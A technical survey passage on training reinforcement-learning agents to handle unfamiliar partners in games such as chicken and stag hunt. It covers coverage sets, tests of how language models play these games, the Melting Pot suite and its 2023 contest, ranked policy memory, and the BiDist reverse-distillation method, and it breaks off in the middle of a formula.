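Repetition can make the best policy depend on the partner. Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds and the partner cooperates until the agent defects once, then defects forever. An agent that always defects earns 5 + 49 = 54, while one that cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 152. Against a partner that cooperates unconditionally, always defecting is best and earns 250. The two partners act differently only after the agent defects, so a training run in which everyone cooperates would never reveal the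 difference.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) suggests grouping partners by the best response to them. A *coverage set* contains at least one best response to every possible partner, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some partner without one. The paper defines it for games with a common reward, but the idea also applies to other games. A minimal set has one policy for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two for chicken, and three for coordination on three colours. If a training pool for chicken already contains a partner that always plays dove, adding one that plays dove 70% of the time is of little use, because the best response to both is hawk. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues choose test partners whose best responses differ, not just their behaviour.

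### Telling partners apart

Training with both hawks and doves is not enough if the agent cannot tell them apart. Suppose half of its partners always play hawk and half always play dove. An agent that does not know which kind it has met earns 2.5 on average whatever it does, just as it would against a partner that randomises evenly. An agent that recognises its partner can play hawk against doves for 5 and dove against hawks for 2, an average of 3.5.

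More generally, let q be the share of doves among the partners. Always playing dove earns 2 + q on average, always playing hawk earns 5q, and choosing the best response each time earns 2 + 3q. Recognition is therefore worth

(2 + 3q) − max(2 + q, 5q) = 2 × min(q, 1 − q).

Telling the two types of partner apart gains the learner 1 point when the types are equally common, but only 0.2 when 90% of the partners are of one type. A training pool with a few unusual partners therefore gives the learner only a weak incentive to distinguish them.

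Partial recognition also helps. With an even mix of partners, an agent that identifies its partner correctly with probability r earns 1.5 + 2r on average. This is no better than a fixed action when r is one half, but each additional 10 percentage points of accuracy adds 0.2.

An agent can therefore learn to respond to each type by training with shifted partners, but only if it can tell the types apart. It might see something about the partner before choosing, like the identity numbers in Chicken Coop, or it might remember earlier rounds. If each partner stays for n rounds and never changes its action, the agent can identify it after one round. The agent then averages 2.5 in the first round and 3.5 in every later one, or 3.5 − 1/n overall.

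Partners that respond to the agent's behaviour are harder to identify. Zintgraf and colleagues tested this with three hand-coded partners, which swerve after the agent has swerved once, twice and three times in a row, respectively. A game lasted 13 rounds, and the agent could identify its partner only from its actions. The best plan is to swerve until the partner swerves too, which reveals the partner's type. From then on, the agent swerves just often enough to make the partner swerve again and then goes straight to collect the 8 points.

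In the long run, this earns 4 points per round against the most easily persuaded partner, 2.67 against the next and 2 against the most stubborn, or about 2.89 on average. An agent that can't tell the partners apart and repeats a fixed cycle does best by swerving three times before going straight, which averages 2.25. The researchers' agent and a simpler recurrent network, which both had access to the history of play, quickly learned the best plan. A variant did worse when its model of the partner stored only a fixed type and didn't track how many times the agent had swerved.

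Rahman and colleagues describe many ad hoc teamwork agents as having two parts, one that infers the teammate's policy and one that plays the best response to it. Weis and colleagues got both abilities from a single sequence model by varying its training partners. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, each agent played half its games against other learners and half against randomly generated fixed policies, without being told which it was facing. An agent trained only against the random policies learned to infer its partner's strategy during a game and move towards the best response.

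Partners can exploit an agent's ability to adapt. Weis and colleagues froze the agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, which learned to manipulate it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such manipulators trained together, however, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Agents trained on the full mixture of partners also learned to cooperate, but they ended up defecting if the researchers removed the random policies or told the agents whom they were facing. Agents that were told their partner's identity no longer had to infer it during play, which removed the pressure that had led to cooperation.

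### Language models with different partners

Language models provide a recent test of how well behaviour with copies predicts behaviour with others. In *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested all 12 ordered pairings of four different open models, Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion). Each pairing played four games, with 50 rounds per game and ten repetitions. The models saw the payoffs and the history of play, and were told to maximise their own total payoff.

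Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the games were Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes and Matching Pennies. In Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt a stag earn 4 each, a player who hunts a stag alone earns nothing, and a player who hunts a hare earns 3 whatever the other player does. In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same event, but one prefers the opera and the other football. In Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't.

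The researchers measured how far the frequencies of the players' actions were from the nearest Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, 0 means that both always defect and 2 means that both always cooperate. When the models had to answer with a single word, the average distances were:

| Game | Smallest model with itself | Smallest model with a larger one | Two different larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
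| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 | 0.07–0.09 | 2.00 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.00 | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.03 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.00–0.18 |
| Matching Pennies | 0.43 | 0.29–0.38 | 0.01–0.04 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of the three larger models always cooperated with copies of itself, and they always cooperated with one another. With the smallest model, they defected almost throughout. The distances of 0.07 to 0.09 are what two players would produce if each cooperated in about two of the 50 rounds. (An earlier version of the paper reported 1.24 for the smallest model with itself, from a single run. The 0.05 in the table is an average over 15 runs.)

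Self-play gave no evidence of how the larger models would treat a defector, because their copies never defected. A larger model earned 3 points per round with another large model but about 1 with the smallest. Most of this sharp drop was not a cost in the sense defined above. If the smallest model would have defected anyway, cooperating with it would have earned the larger model nothing.

The distance measure can also hide large differences in payoff. In one set of Matching Pennies games, two copies of the larger Llama model alternated between heads and tails in step. Each played heads half the time, so the distance was 0, but the first player won all 50 rounds. In Battle of the Sexes, 11 of the 12 pairings settled mostly or entirely on the opera, the first player's preferred option, regardless of which model was the first player. The prompt also listed the opera first, so the models may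 have favoured it for that reason.

Other studies with language models show that self-play results can still be informative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared how often 16 models cooperated with copies of themselves and with other models. Most cooperated with other models about as often as with copies, or less, so a model's cooperation rate in self-play was a rough upper bound on its rate with others. *SocialGym* (2026) tested models on Werewolf, a game in which a hidden minority, the werewolves, tries to eliminate the other players. GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models but only 37% against itself. A likely reason is that GPT-5-mini is better at catching werewolves than the other models are.

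None of the four models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied had trained by self-play on these games, so the results show that models' behaviour with copies of themselves can mislead, but not that self-play training caused the problem. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers renamed "Cooperate" and "Defect" as "Circle" and "Square" and described the prisoner's dilemma neutrally, the larger models' cooperation with copies fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, while the smallest model's rose from 2% to 72%.

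## Held-out hawks and doves in Melting Pot

Google DeepMind's Melting Pot lets researchers test how an agent treats unfamiliar partners by supplying ready-made ones from outside its training. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 games and about 85 tests. The later version by Agapiou and colleagues has more than 50 games and 250 tests.

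### Replacing some of the players

Melting Pot calls a game environment a *substrate*. Designers may train their agents in it by any method and for as long as they like. In the test, some players come from this trained group, the *focal population*, and the rest come from a *background population* of bots that the focal agents have never met. A substrate with a particular set of bots is a *scenario*. The focal agents know the map and the rules, so only the bots are new to them. They cannot train further, but they can react to what they see and remember during an episode.

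The score is the average return of the focal players. If there are m of them and player i collects a total reward of Rᵢ, the score is

(R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ) / m.

The bots' rewards do not count toward the score. In *visitor mode*, most players are bots, and a focal agent usually has to adapt to their habits. In *resident mode*, most players are focal agents, and the scenario tests whether their way of playing holds up when a few bots are present. The 2021 version also has a mode without bots, in which every player is a copy of a single trained policy.

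The bots are reinforcement learners too, but their designers choose what to reward. The software registers events such as a player picking up an item, and designers can attach a *pseudo-reward* to any of them. To get a committed dove, for example, they can reward a bot for collecting dove items, regardless of its score in the game. For more complex behavior, they train one network to pursue several goals on command and then write a short script that switches between the goals. A scripted bot can play dove until another player plays hawk against it, and play hawk from then on. Before using a bot, the designers run it with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it does not behave as intended.

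Leibo and colleagues state that focal agents trained only with one another cannot do well unless they explored behaviour similar to the bots' during training.

### Gathering red and green items

In *Chicken in the matrix*, the suite's video game version of chicken, players walk around a map and pick up red items, which stand for hawk, and green items, which stand for dove. When one player hits another with a beam, the two have an encounter and receive rewards according to the chicken payoffs given earlier.

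A player's inventory determines its strategy. Everyone starts with one item of each colour, and the share of green items is the player's probability of playing dove. Suppose player 1 has collected five green items and player 2 five red ones. Player 1 now plays dove with probability 6/7 and player 2 with probability 1/7. The game draws no random actions and simply pays the expected value. Player 1 receives

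(6/7 × 1/7) × 3 + (6/7 × 6/7) × 2 + (1/7 × 1/7) × 5 + (1/7 × 6/7) × 0 = 95/49 ≈ 1.94,

and the same sum from player 2's side gives 200/49, or about 4.08. If player 1 had collected five red items instead, it would have received only 45/49, or about 0.92. Choosing the wrong colour therefore costs about 1 point here, compared with 2 in the plain matrix game. The cost approaches 2 as both players collect more items, but collecting takes time that they could spend on further encounters.

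Each player sees only its own inventory and the nearby part of the map. An agent can still watch which colour a partner picks up and collect the other one. It can also work out from its reward what the partner was carrying.

The game has two versions. In *Repeated*, two players meet repeatedly, with a 5-step break after each encounter. In *Arena*, eight players choose whom to approach, and each encounter takes both participants out of the game for 50 steps. Episodes last at least 1,000 steps and then end at a random time. Trained players in *Repeated* usually have more than 50 encounters.

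### The right reply to each partner

The Repeated version has ten scenarios. The table lists the main types of partner, the reply that Agapiou and colleagues recommend, and what that reply would earn per encounter if each player's inventory were all red or all green.

| Partner | Good reply | Earns per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Always dove | Hawk | 5 |
| Always hawk | Dove | 2 |
| One of these two, unknown which | Find out, then play the opposite | 5 or 2 |
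| Dove until the agent plays hawk once, then always hawk | Dove | 3 |
| The same, but tolerates one hawk | Mostly dove | about 3 |
| Tit-for-tat (repeats the agent's last action) | Alternate hawk and dove | 3.5 |
| Dove for a while, then hawk | Hawk, then dove | 5, then 2 |
| Hawk until punished, then tit-for-tat | Hawk at first, then alternate | 0, then 3.5 |

The reply to tit-for-tat, alternating between hawk and dove, is specific to chicken. The agent plays hawk while its partner plays dove, then dove while its partner plays hawk, and averages (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same alternation would average only 2.5, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

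In two further scenarios, the tit-for-tat partner sometimes plays hawk when it should play dove. An agent that keeps alternating regardless loses 5 points on that encounter and nothing afterwards. But an agent might have learned to alternate by copying its partner's last action. This works just as well while the partner makes no mistakes, so training with a reliable partner would never reveal the difference. After the first accidental hawk, both players have just played hawk, so they keep copying each other and earn nothing for the rest of the episode.

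Some partners call for opposite replies but look the same at the start. A committed hawk and a hawk that gives in to punishment both begin with hawk. Dove is right against the committed one, while punishing the other costs 2 points per attempt and then earns 1.5 more than dove in every later encounter. Similarly, a committed dove looks just like an unforgiving retaliator until someone plays hawk. Over 50 encounters, an agent that always plays dove earns 150 with either of them. An agent that opens with hawk and continues if nothing happens earns 250 with the committed dove. With the retaliator it earns 5 once and then 2 in each of the other 49 encounters, 103 in all. Opening with hawk therefore pays if the chance p of meeting a committed dove satisfies

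100p > 47(1 − p), or p > 0.32.

An agent that has never played with these partners cannot determine p, so its score depends partly on whether the behavior it learned in training happens to suit the mix the test designers chose.

Arena has seven scenarios with similar co-players. In some, one focal agent visits either seven doves or seven retaliators with different degrees of patience. Three focal agents can also visit a random mix of committed hawks and doves. In the two resident scenarios, five focal agents are joined by either three committed hawks or three committed doves.

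Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal agents can score high against the three dove bots by playing hawk, but they must be selective. If encounters were random, four of the seven players a focal agent might meet would be from its own group. Five agents that always played hawk would average 15/7, or about 2.1, because they would often clash with one another. Always playing dove would average 3. Playing hawk against the bots and dove against their own group would average 27/7, or about 3.9, so agents in resident mode gain a good deal from recognising their own group.

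### What the first baselines learned

Leibo and colleagues tested three reinforcement learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, which was then among the strongest for single agents; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. In chicken, eight agents trained together for a billion steps each. The researchers also trained a variant of each algorithm in which the players shared all rewards equally. For comparison, they trained an "exploiter" directly on each test scenario to estimate roughly what a best response would earn.

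The 2021 chicken scenarios differed somewhat from the later ones. One used "gullible" bots, which look for partners collecting green items and play hawk against them. The table shows the average return per episode and the range across the three algorithms.

| Situation | Selfish reward | Shared reward | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 12.5–15.6 | 22.3–24.7 | – |
| One agent visits seven doves | 70.2–76.7 | 21.2–33.7 | 98.9 |
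| Four agents meet four hawks or doves | 12.0–15.6 | 11.6–12.3 | 15.2 |
| Five agents receive three hawks | 8.4–11.9 | 10.8–11.2 | 14.1 |
| One agent visits seven gullible bots | 13.2–14.1 | 7.0–7.7 | 14.3 |
| Two agents visit six retaliators | 24.6–30.1 | 15.6–17.7 | 36.4 |
| Copies of one policy | 11.5–14.8 | 21.1–21.7 | – |

Returns are so high among the doves because, after an encounter, only the player with the smaller reward left the game, for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. A hawk that met a dove stayed in and could go straight on to the next one. The later version dropped this rule.

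The selfish agents did fairly well with unfamiliar players, earning more than 70% of the exploiter's return with doves and between 60% and 84% with hawks. This is presumably because they had trained as eight separate learners and seen a fair amount of both hawk and dove play from one another. The hawk scenario is also a mild test, because the focal agents outnumbered the hawks.

The agents with shared reward did much better than the selfish ones in training but much worse among doves, even though doves are familiar to agents trained to maximise the group's total. No preference shift is needed to explain this. Two doves are nearly the best result for the group, so these agents had little reason to learn to exploit a dove, but the test score includes only the focal agent's own reward. Leibo and colleagues also found that the shared-reward agents enormously improved the bots' returns in chicken.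 The gains were slightly unequal, probably because not every bot found one of these agents to exploit.

Two other games gave a more striking result. Stag Hunt has the payoffs given earlier, except that a hare hunter earns 2 instead of 3. Bach or Stravinsky is Battle of the Sexes with concerts. Agents with shared reward matched or nearly matched the selfish ones in training, then fell towards the level of random play in the tests. With the OPRE algorithm, the returns were:

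| Situation | Selfish reward | Shared reward | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 |
| Visiting stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 |
| Visiting hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training | 10.4 | 10.6 | 0.4 |
| Visiting players who choose Bach | 8.9 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

Leibo and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, arguing that agents that had learned only to cooperate became exploitable by defectors. This could explain the poor result among hare hunters, since a stag hunter who never met a hare hunter in training had no reason to learn to switch. But players who choose Bach are not defectors, and the agents' performance also fell among stag hunters, where hunting stags was the right choice.

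The old removal rule may be part of the reason. When two stag hunters met, they earned the same reward, and the game broke the tie by removing the one who had been hit. A selfish agent therefore had good reason to strike first, so that it could stay and earn more. An agent trained with shared rewards had little reason to do so, because it hardly mattered which of the two stayed. It would tend to earn less in a test that counts only its own return, even with partners who prefer the same action.

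The later experiments fit this reading, though they do not prove it. Agapiou and colleagues removed both players after each encounter, trained three runs per game instead of one, and again gave each agent a billion steps. Shared-reward agents still did worse on average across the suite, but Stag Hunt was now among the games where they did best. Among the algorithms, A3C, slightly modified and renamed ACB, moved from last place to first, and V-MPO dropped from first to second. The researchers suspect the main cause was a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021 and the other two did not. Differences between algorithms on this suite can evidently depend on details that have little to do with how well agents handle unfamiliar partners.

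It is also not always clear what counts as a good score. Agapiou and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the game Coins, random play did so badly that all the trained agents looked successful, although none had learned to cooperate.

### A contest won by hand-written rules

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a public contest based on the suite in 2023. The organisers chose four games, which did not include chicken: the Arena version of the prisoner's dilemma, and games about cleaning a shared river, agreeing on which berries to plant, and dividing territory. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. In a second phase they received scores on 12 of the 51 hidden scenarios and could still adjust their agents. The final ranking used all 51, normally with 80 episodes each.

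Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier baseline. Several of these used reinforcement learning, but the winner was a set of hand-written policies, one for each game. Their designers watched them play, found weaknesses and corrected the rules one by one.

The winning entry mostly avoided the problem of unfamiliar partners. In the territory game, each focal agent began with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. The agents identified any neighbour that did not perform the same routine as a bot, attacked it when it came within reach, and painted over its walls. In the river game, the agents first lined up along the west wall, and the two nearest the water became the cleaners. Another of the top six teams, which trained its agents with reinforcement learning, hand-coded a similar recognition routine for the territory game.

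These routines are conventions, like the choice of side in the corridor, but here the agents also used them to recognize each other, and strangers did worse because they didn't know the routines.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often left the background bots with low returns, especially when the policies were hand-written. In one recording, two focal agents eliminate the only bot and divide its territory between them. The top two teams also ranked highest because they did well in a few games, and they did very badly in others. The organisers had wanted to reward agents that achieve their goals in ways that also benefit the group, but the ranking used focal returns alone. They concluded that a future contest should score each game separately, vary the hidden scenarios more and measure everyone's welfare.

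In the 2021 chicken results, the agents that did most for the bots received the lower scores. The focal return is a reasonable measure of whether an agent finds a profitable reply to its partners, which is mainly what this subject requires. It does not measure cooperation, however, and in resident mode it does not separate encounters with strangers from other encounters.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, examined where the winners had gained their points. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the social abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The researchers estimated how well each entry did when a scenario required a given ability and when it required none. The leading entries stood out mainly when no such ability was required. Some lower-ranked entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions. This pattern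 included entries that had learned their policies, so an entry could do well in the easier scenarios without hand-written rules. The estimates are rough, because some abilities appeared in only a few scenarios and several labels always occurred together.

### Work since the contest

Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot an unsolved problem in 2024, and researchers have continued to use it. In *Hypothetical Minds*, Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024) built an agent around a language model that writes down guesses about the other players' strategies. The agent keeps the guesses that correctly predict their behaviour and uses them to plan. It did significantly better than earlier language-model agents and reinforcement learners across a range of the suite's games. The agent can revise its guess during the episode, which addresses the difficulty of partners who look alike at first.

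*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) also trains agents to adapt to unknown partners, using games that include chicken and Stag Hunt. Feng and colleagues use the Repeated version of chicken to test their stand-in teammates.

The contest's successor replaced the pixel worlds with social situations described in language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) keeps the central idea of judging agents by how well they do with unfamiliar partners when interests partly conflict. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues for using such games to train language-model agents as well as test them, with reputations that persist from one encounter to the next.

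## Training against one's own past: ranked policy memory

Melting Pot's bots appear only in the test, so variety among the training partners must come from elsewhere. The easiest source is the learner's own earlier policies. *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) makes more use of them than ordinary self-play does. Its method, *ranked policy memory*, saves policies throughout a single training run, sorts them by score, and fills many of the training games with a mixture of strong, middling and weak ones.

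Their opening example is a stag hunt in which two hunters with bows train on a group reward and learn to shoot the stag together. In the test, one hunter is paired with a partner who hunts only hares, but the hunter keeps trying for the stag. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Complex Sequential Decision-Making* (Qiu, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the published version of the work, adds a partner who may help with the stag only after catching a hare.

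### Filing policies by score

After each training update, the algorithm notes the average return R that the current policies earn in the training game. It then saves them under the rank

κ = ψ × ⌊R/ψ⌋,

where ψ is the width of a rank and the brackets mean rounding down. If ψ is 1, returns of 4.2 and 4.9 both belong to rank 4, and a return of 5.1 belongs to rank 5. (The published formula has an extra factor that would send exact multiples of ψ to rank 0. This is presumably a slip, since the text assigns every return from κ up to κ + ψ to rank κ.)

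In half of the episodes, policies drawn from the memory control the players. For each player, the algorithm picks a rank uniformly at random and then picks one of the policies saved in that rank. In the other half, the current policy controls every player. The learner updates on all of the episodes, including those that only its predecessors played.

The ranks solve two problems. A pool of recent policies loses the weak and middling ones, because late in training every recent policy is fairly skilled. A pool that keeps everything fills with weak policies, because agents spend a long time exploring before they improve. In Stag Hunt, the final memory held more than 600 policies with low returns. Suppose a memory has 1,000 policies in 15 ranks, with 600 in the lowest. If every policy is equally likely to be drawn, 60% of the draws come from the lowest rank, and 36% of encounters are between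 two of its policies. Drawing the rank first, with each rank equally likely, cuts these figures to about 7% and 0.4%. A middling rank with only ten policies also gets about 7% of the draws, instead of 1%.

### Results in Melting Pot

The researchers used six games from the 2021 suite: chicken, Stag Hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, the river-cleaning game, and two games in which players match colours. In *pure coordination* all three colours are worth the same, and in *rational coordination* some are worth more. They tested one scenario per game in the preprint and 17 scenarios in all in the thesis. Training lasted 200 million frames, with three or four runs per method. All agents shared one policy network.

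Qiu and colleagues added the memory to MAPPO, a version of PPO in which a central network uses every agent's observations during training to estimate returns. They compared it with MAPPO alone and four other methods, including OPRE. The closest competing method was heuristic fictitious self-play, which also saves old policies but does not rank them. It uses the latest policy 70% of the time and an older one otherwise.

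The ranked memory outperformed MAPPO in all 17 scenarios. In Stag Hunt, unranked self-play was still competitive, even with seven hare hunters, the situation that motivated the method. In chicken, the ranked memory clearly did best with seven committed doves and with the "gullible" bots that play hawk against doves. A third chicken scenario used retaliators, but neither version of the study used the suite's committed hawks, so the chicken results offer little evidence about the partner that matters most here.

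To see how much the ranks contribute, Qiu removed them and, separately, made them 100 to 250 times wider. The last column gives the exploiter's return for comparison.

| Scenario | Ranks | Widest ranks | No ranks | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination, one committed bot | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 4.4 |
| Pure coordination, seven bots on colour B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Pure coordination, seven bots on colour C | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 3.2 |
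| Prisoner's dilemma, seven cooperators | 13.90 | 3.20 | 10.11 | 55.7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, retaliators (first test) | 19.60 | 14.96 | 10.41 | 60.8 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, retaliators (second test) | 22.31 | 9.76 | 10.28 | 36.8 |

Ranking helped in every row, though the narrowest width was not always best. Qiu argues that unranked self-play needs careful tuning for each game because its results depend heavily on how often it draws old policies, whereas the ranked memory used a probability of one half in every game. But the ranked memory's ψ also needed tuning. It ranged from 0.01 in pure coordination to 1 in chicken, and Qiu acknowledges that finding a good value may take several attempts.

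The scores are also only 7% to 61% of the exploiter's. Unfamiliar partners are probably only part of the reason, since agents at this level can still gain a lot by playing the game better. With seven stag hunters, the agent trained with the memory earned about 14. The selfish OPRE agents of Leibo and colleagues had earned 34.1 there without such a memory, after much longer training. The best training returns were similarly far apart, at just over 14 for the ranked memory and 29.5 for OPRE. The ranked memory also gave the best results in the training games, so some of its advantage in the tests may be general skill rather than a better response to strangers.

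### Two headline figures

The preprint reports an average improvement of about 402% over MAPPO across its six scenarios. The abstract of the conference version, *RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), gives 818% without specifying the baseline or the number of scenarios. The larger figure is probably the average over the wider set of 17 scenarios. Taken literally, these figures mean that returns were on average about five and nine times the baseline's.

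A percentage gain divides the improvement by the old score, so it can be very large when the old score is close to zero. In the table above, adding ranks raises the return with one committed bot in pure coordination from 0.18 to 0.78, a gain of 333%. In the first test with retaliators, it raises the return from 10.41 to 19.60, a gain of only 88%. As a share of the exploiter's return, however, the two improvements are about the same size, from 4% to 18% and from 17% to 32%. A few scenarios in which MAPPO earned almost nothing could therefore account for most of either headline figure.

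### Variety of skill and variety of preference

The memory reliably contains players of different skill. It contains players with different preferences only if the training run itself passed through those preferences.

Consider a run of chicken in which a shared policy trains on the team's total reward. It begins by collecting items at random and drifts towards playing dove about seven times in eight, the optimum calculated earlier. Three of the policies it saves along the way might look like this:

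| Saved policy | Green and red items | Probability of dove | Payoff with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Clumsy dove | 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 2.89 |
| Skilled dove | 6 and 1 | 0.86 | 3.06 |

Their returns over an episode differ even more, because skilled players collect faster and fit in more encounters. The algorithm would probably put them in three different ranks and draw from each equally often, but it would not produce a hawk however many times it drew.

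It also gives the learner no reason to pay attention to its partner. If x is the partner's probability of playing dove, the team's expected total is 7 − x when the learner plays dove and 7x when it plays hawk, so dove is the better reply to all three policies. An agent trained with the same three partners for its own reward would do at least as well by always playing hawk. Under either reward, one action is a best reply to every policy in the memory. The agent trained on the team's total would then fail to exploit a partner that always plays dove, and the agent trained on its own reward would clash with a partner that always plays hawk.

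Selfish training can partly repair this. A learner that meets only doves learns to play hawk, the algorithm saves that policy, and later draws include it. But a selfish shared policy tends to settle at playing hawk half the time, so its saved versions may all lean only slightly towards hawk or dove.

Coordination games lack even this correction. With the payoffs in these experiments, hunting a stag earns 4x if the partner does so with probability x, and hunting a hare earns 2. Once x exceeds one half, the stag is the better choice, and each further move towards it increases its advantage. The memory then fills with stag hunters of every skill level, and it contains committed hare hunters only if the agents preferred hares at some stage of training. Whether the method solves its own opening example therefore depends on the path that training happened to take.

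The pure coordination scores are consistent with this. Colours B and C are worth the same, and the exploiter earned 3.2 with either, but the agents trained with the ranked memory earned 0.70 with partners committed to C and 0.23 with partners committed to B. The difference could arise because the training runs settled more often on C, but with so few runs it could also be noise.

### Why a beginner's hawk is not enough

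The memory does contain hawk play, since beginners play hawk half the time, but the learner gains little from it. A beginner that has just played hawk is still only 50% likely to play it again, so the learner earns 2.5 on average with either action. A committed hawk will almost certainly repeat hawk, in which case the learner earns 2 by playing dove and nothing by playing hawk. An agent that practises with beginners can correctly learn to ignore its partner's last action, which is the wrong habit when it meets a committed hawk.

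Beginners sometimes look committed to hawk by accident. A beginner who picks up five items at random gets all red once in 32 times, and dove is then the better selfish reply. A learner could develop the right habit from these cases, but they are rare. In the memory of 1,000 policies described above, a given player is a beginner with five red items in about 0.1% of episodes. Without ranks, the figure would be 0.9% because the share of beginners would be larger.

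Sorting by return can also hide real hawks. Two skilled hawks earn almost nothing together, so the algorithm would put them in the same low rank as players who can barely collect items. If the lowest rank holds 20 hawks and 600 beginners, a draw produces a hawk about 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% if all 1,000 policies were equally likely. In the corridor, sorting by return cannot separate preferences, because always walking on the right and always walking on the left both score 1.

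Qiu and colleagues mention that policies could instead be sorted by properties of their behaviour, but leave this to future work. Such a memory would sample policies with a rare preference more often, but that preference would still have to arise during training. Fictitious Co-Play, which the thesis discusses as a more resource-intensive alternative, collects partners from several separate runs, which may have settled on different conventions. Feng and colleagues found that ranked memory did worse than plain MAPPO on chicken, and they instead create the missing preferences deliberately.

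## Reverse distillation: a stand-in teammate made to prefer another action

A memory of past policies can supply only policies the learner has already used. Feng and colleagues call the policies that a training run passes through the *inside space* and all other policies the *outside space*. If training produced only doves, a committed hawk is in the outside space. Their method, Bidirectional Distillation (BiDist), therefore creates a partner by copying the learner and pushing the copy away from the learner's choices.

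### Stand-ins among the players

BiDist uses two neural networks with the same structure. One is the learner, and the other controls the *stand-ins*, which Feng and colleagues call the fictitious population. In each training iteration, the algorithm randomly picks some players to be stand-ins for the unfamiliar bots in the test. At least one player always stays under the learner's control, because no test consists only of bots. The stand-ins' network changes only when the algorithm moves it towards or away from the learner, not through training for reward.

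The number of stand-ins depends on a parameter p, which is 0.4 in games with few players and 0.2 in games with many. In the published formula, p is a player's chance of staying with the learner. But Feng and colleagues write that the lower value limits the number of stand-ins in large groups, which makes sense only if p is the chance of becoming a stand-in. With eight players and p at 0.2, there would be about six stand-ins per game under the formula and fewer than two under the other reading. In two-player chicken with p at 0.4, the learner would play a stand-in in 84% of games under the formula and 64% under the other reading.

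### Copying, then reversing

*Distillation* means training one network to reproduce the output probabilities of another. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) used it to compress large networks into small ones. BiDist uses it to copy the learner, and the copy soon falls out of date as the learner keeps training.

To measure how far the copy is from the learner, BiDist uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If P(a) is the learner's probability of action a and Q(a) is the stand-in's, the divergence for a given observation is

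D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) × ln(P(a)/Q(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. If the learner plays dove with probability 0.7 and the stand-in with probability 0.6, it is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.02.

If the stand-in plays dove with probability 0.1 instead, it is 1.03.

The *forward* step adjusts the stand-in network to lower this divergence, averaged over observations from the training games. The *reverse* step uses the same calculation with the sign changed, which raises the divergence. The algorithm takes a forward step after iteration 5, and the learner practises with a copy of itself for the next five iterations. It takes a reverse step after iteration 10, and the learner practises with the altered copy until iteration 15, when the cycle begins again. The learning rate, which controls the size of a step, is 0.001 for forward steps and 0.00001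 for reverse steps. Feng and colleagues chose the smaller rate because too large a change might leave the stand-in unable to play the game.

Suppose reversal worked perfectly in plain chicken. A learner that always plays dove would meet copies that always play dove and reversed copies that always play hawk. If both were equally common, recognising the partner would add 1 point per encounter, the most possible with any mix. In practice, reversed copies are less common because learners also play one another. If a third of partners are reversed copies, recognising them still adds 0.67 points per encounter, compared with none in the earlier example of ranked policy memory.

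### Why a random partner is not enough

Making the stand-in more random would be a simpler way to get an unfamiliar partner, but it could not make the stand-in prefer another action. The *entropy* of a policy, −Σₐ Q(a) × ln Q(a), measures how evenly it spreads its probability, and is highest when all actions are equally likely. If a stand-in plays dove 70% of the time, raising its entropy moves that figure towards 50% but not below it to a preference for hawk, because a policy that plays dove 40% of the time has lower entropy than one that plays it 50% of the time.

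Entropy also doesn't depend on the learner's preference. A stand-in that plays dove 70% of the time has the same entropy as one that plays it 30% of the time, although one shares the learner's preference and the other has the opposite one. An indifferent partner offers little useful practice in chicken, because hawk and dove both earn 2.5 against it.

KL divergence keeps growing as the stand-in moves past indifference and away from the learner's policy. If the learner plays dove with probability 0.7, the divergence is 0.08 when the stand-in plays dove with probability 0.5, 0.34 at 0.3 and 1.03 at 0.1. It grows without limit as the stand-in's probability of dove approaches zero.

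Feng and colleagues prove this for any number of actions. Take a stand-in that chooses evenly among n actions, and move a small amount of probability Δ from the learner's favourite action to another one. If the learner plays its favourite with probability P*, the divergence rises by at least

P* × ln(1 / (1 − (nΔ)²)),

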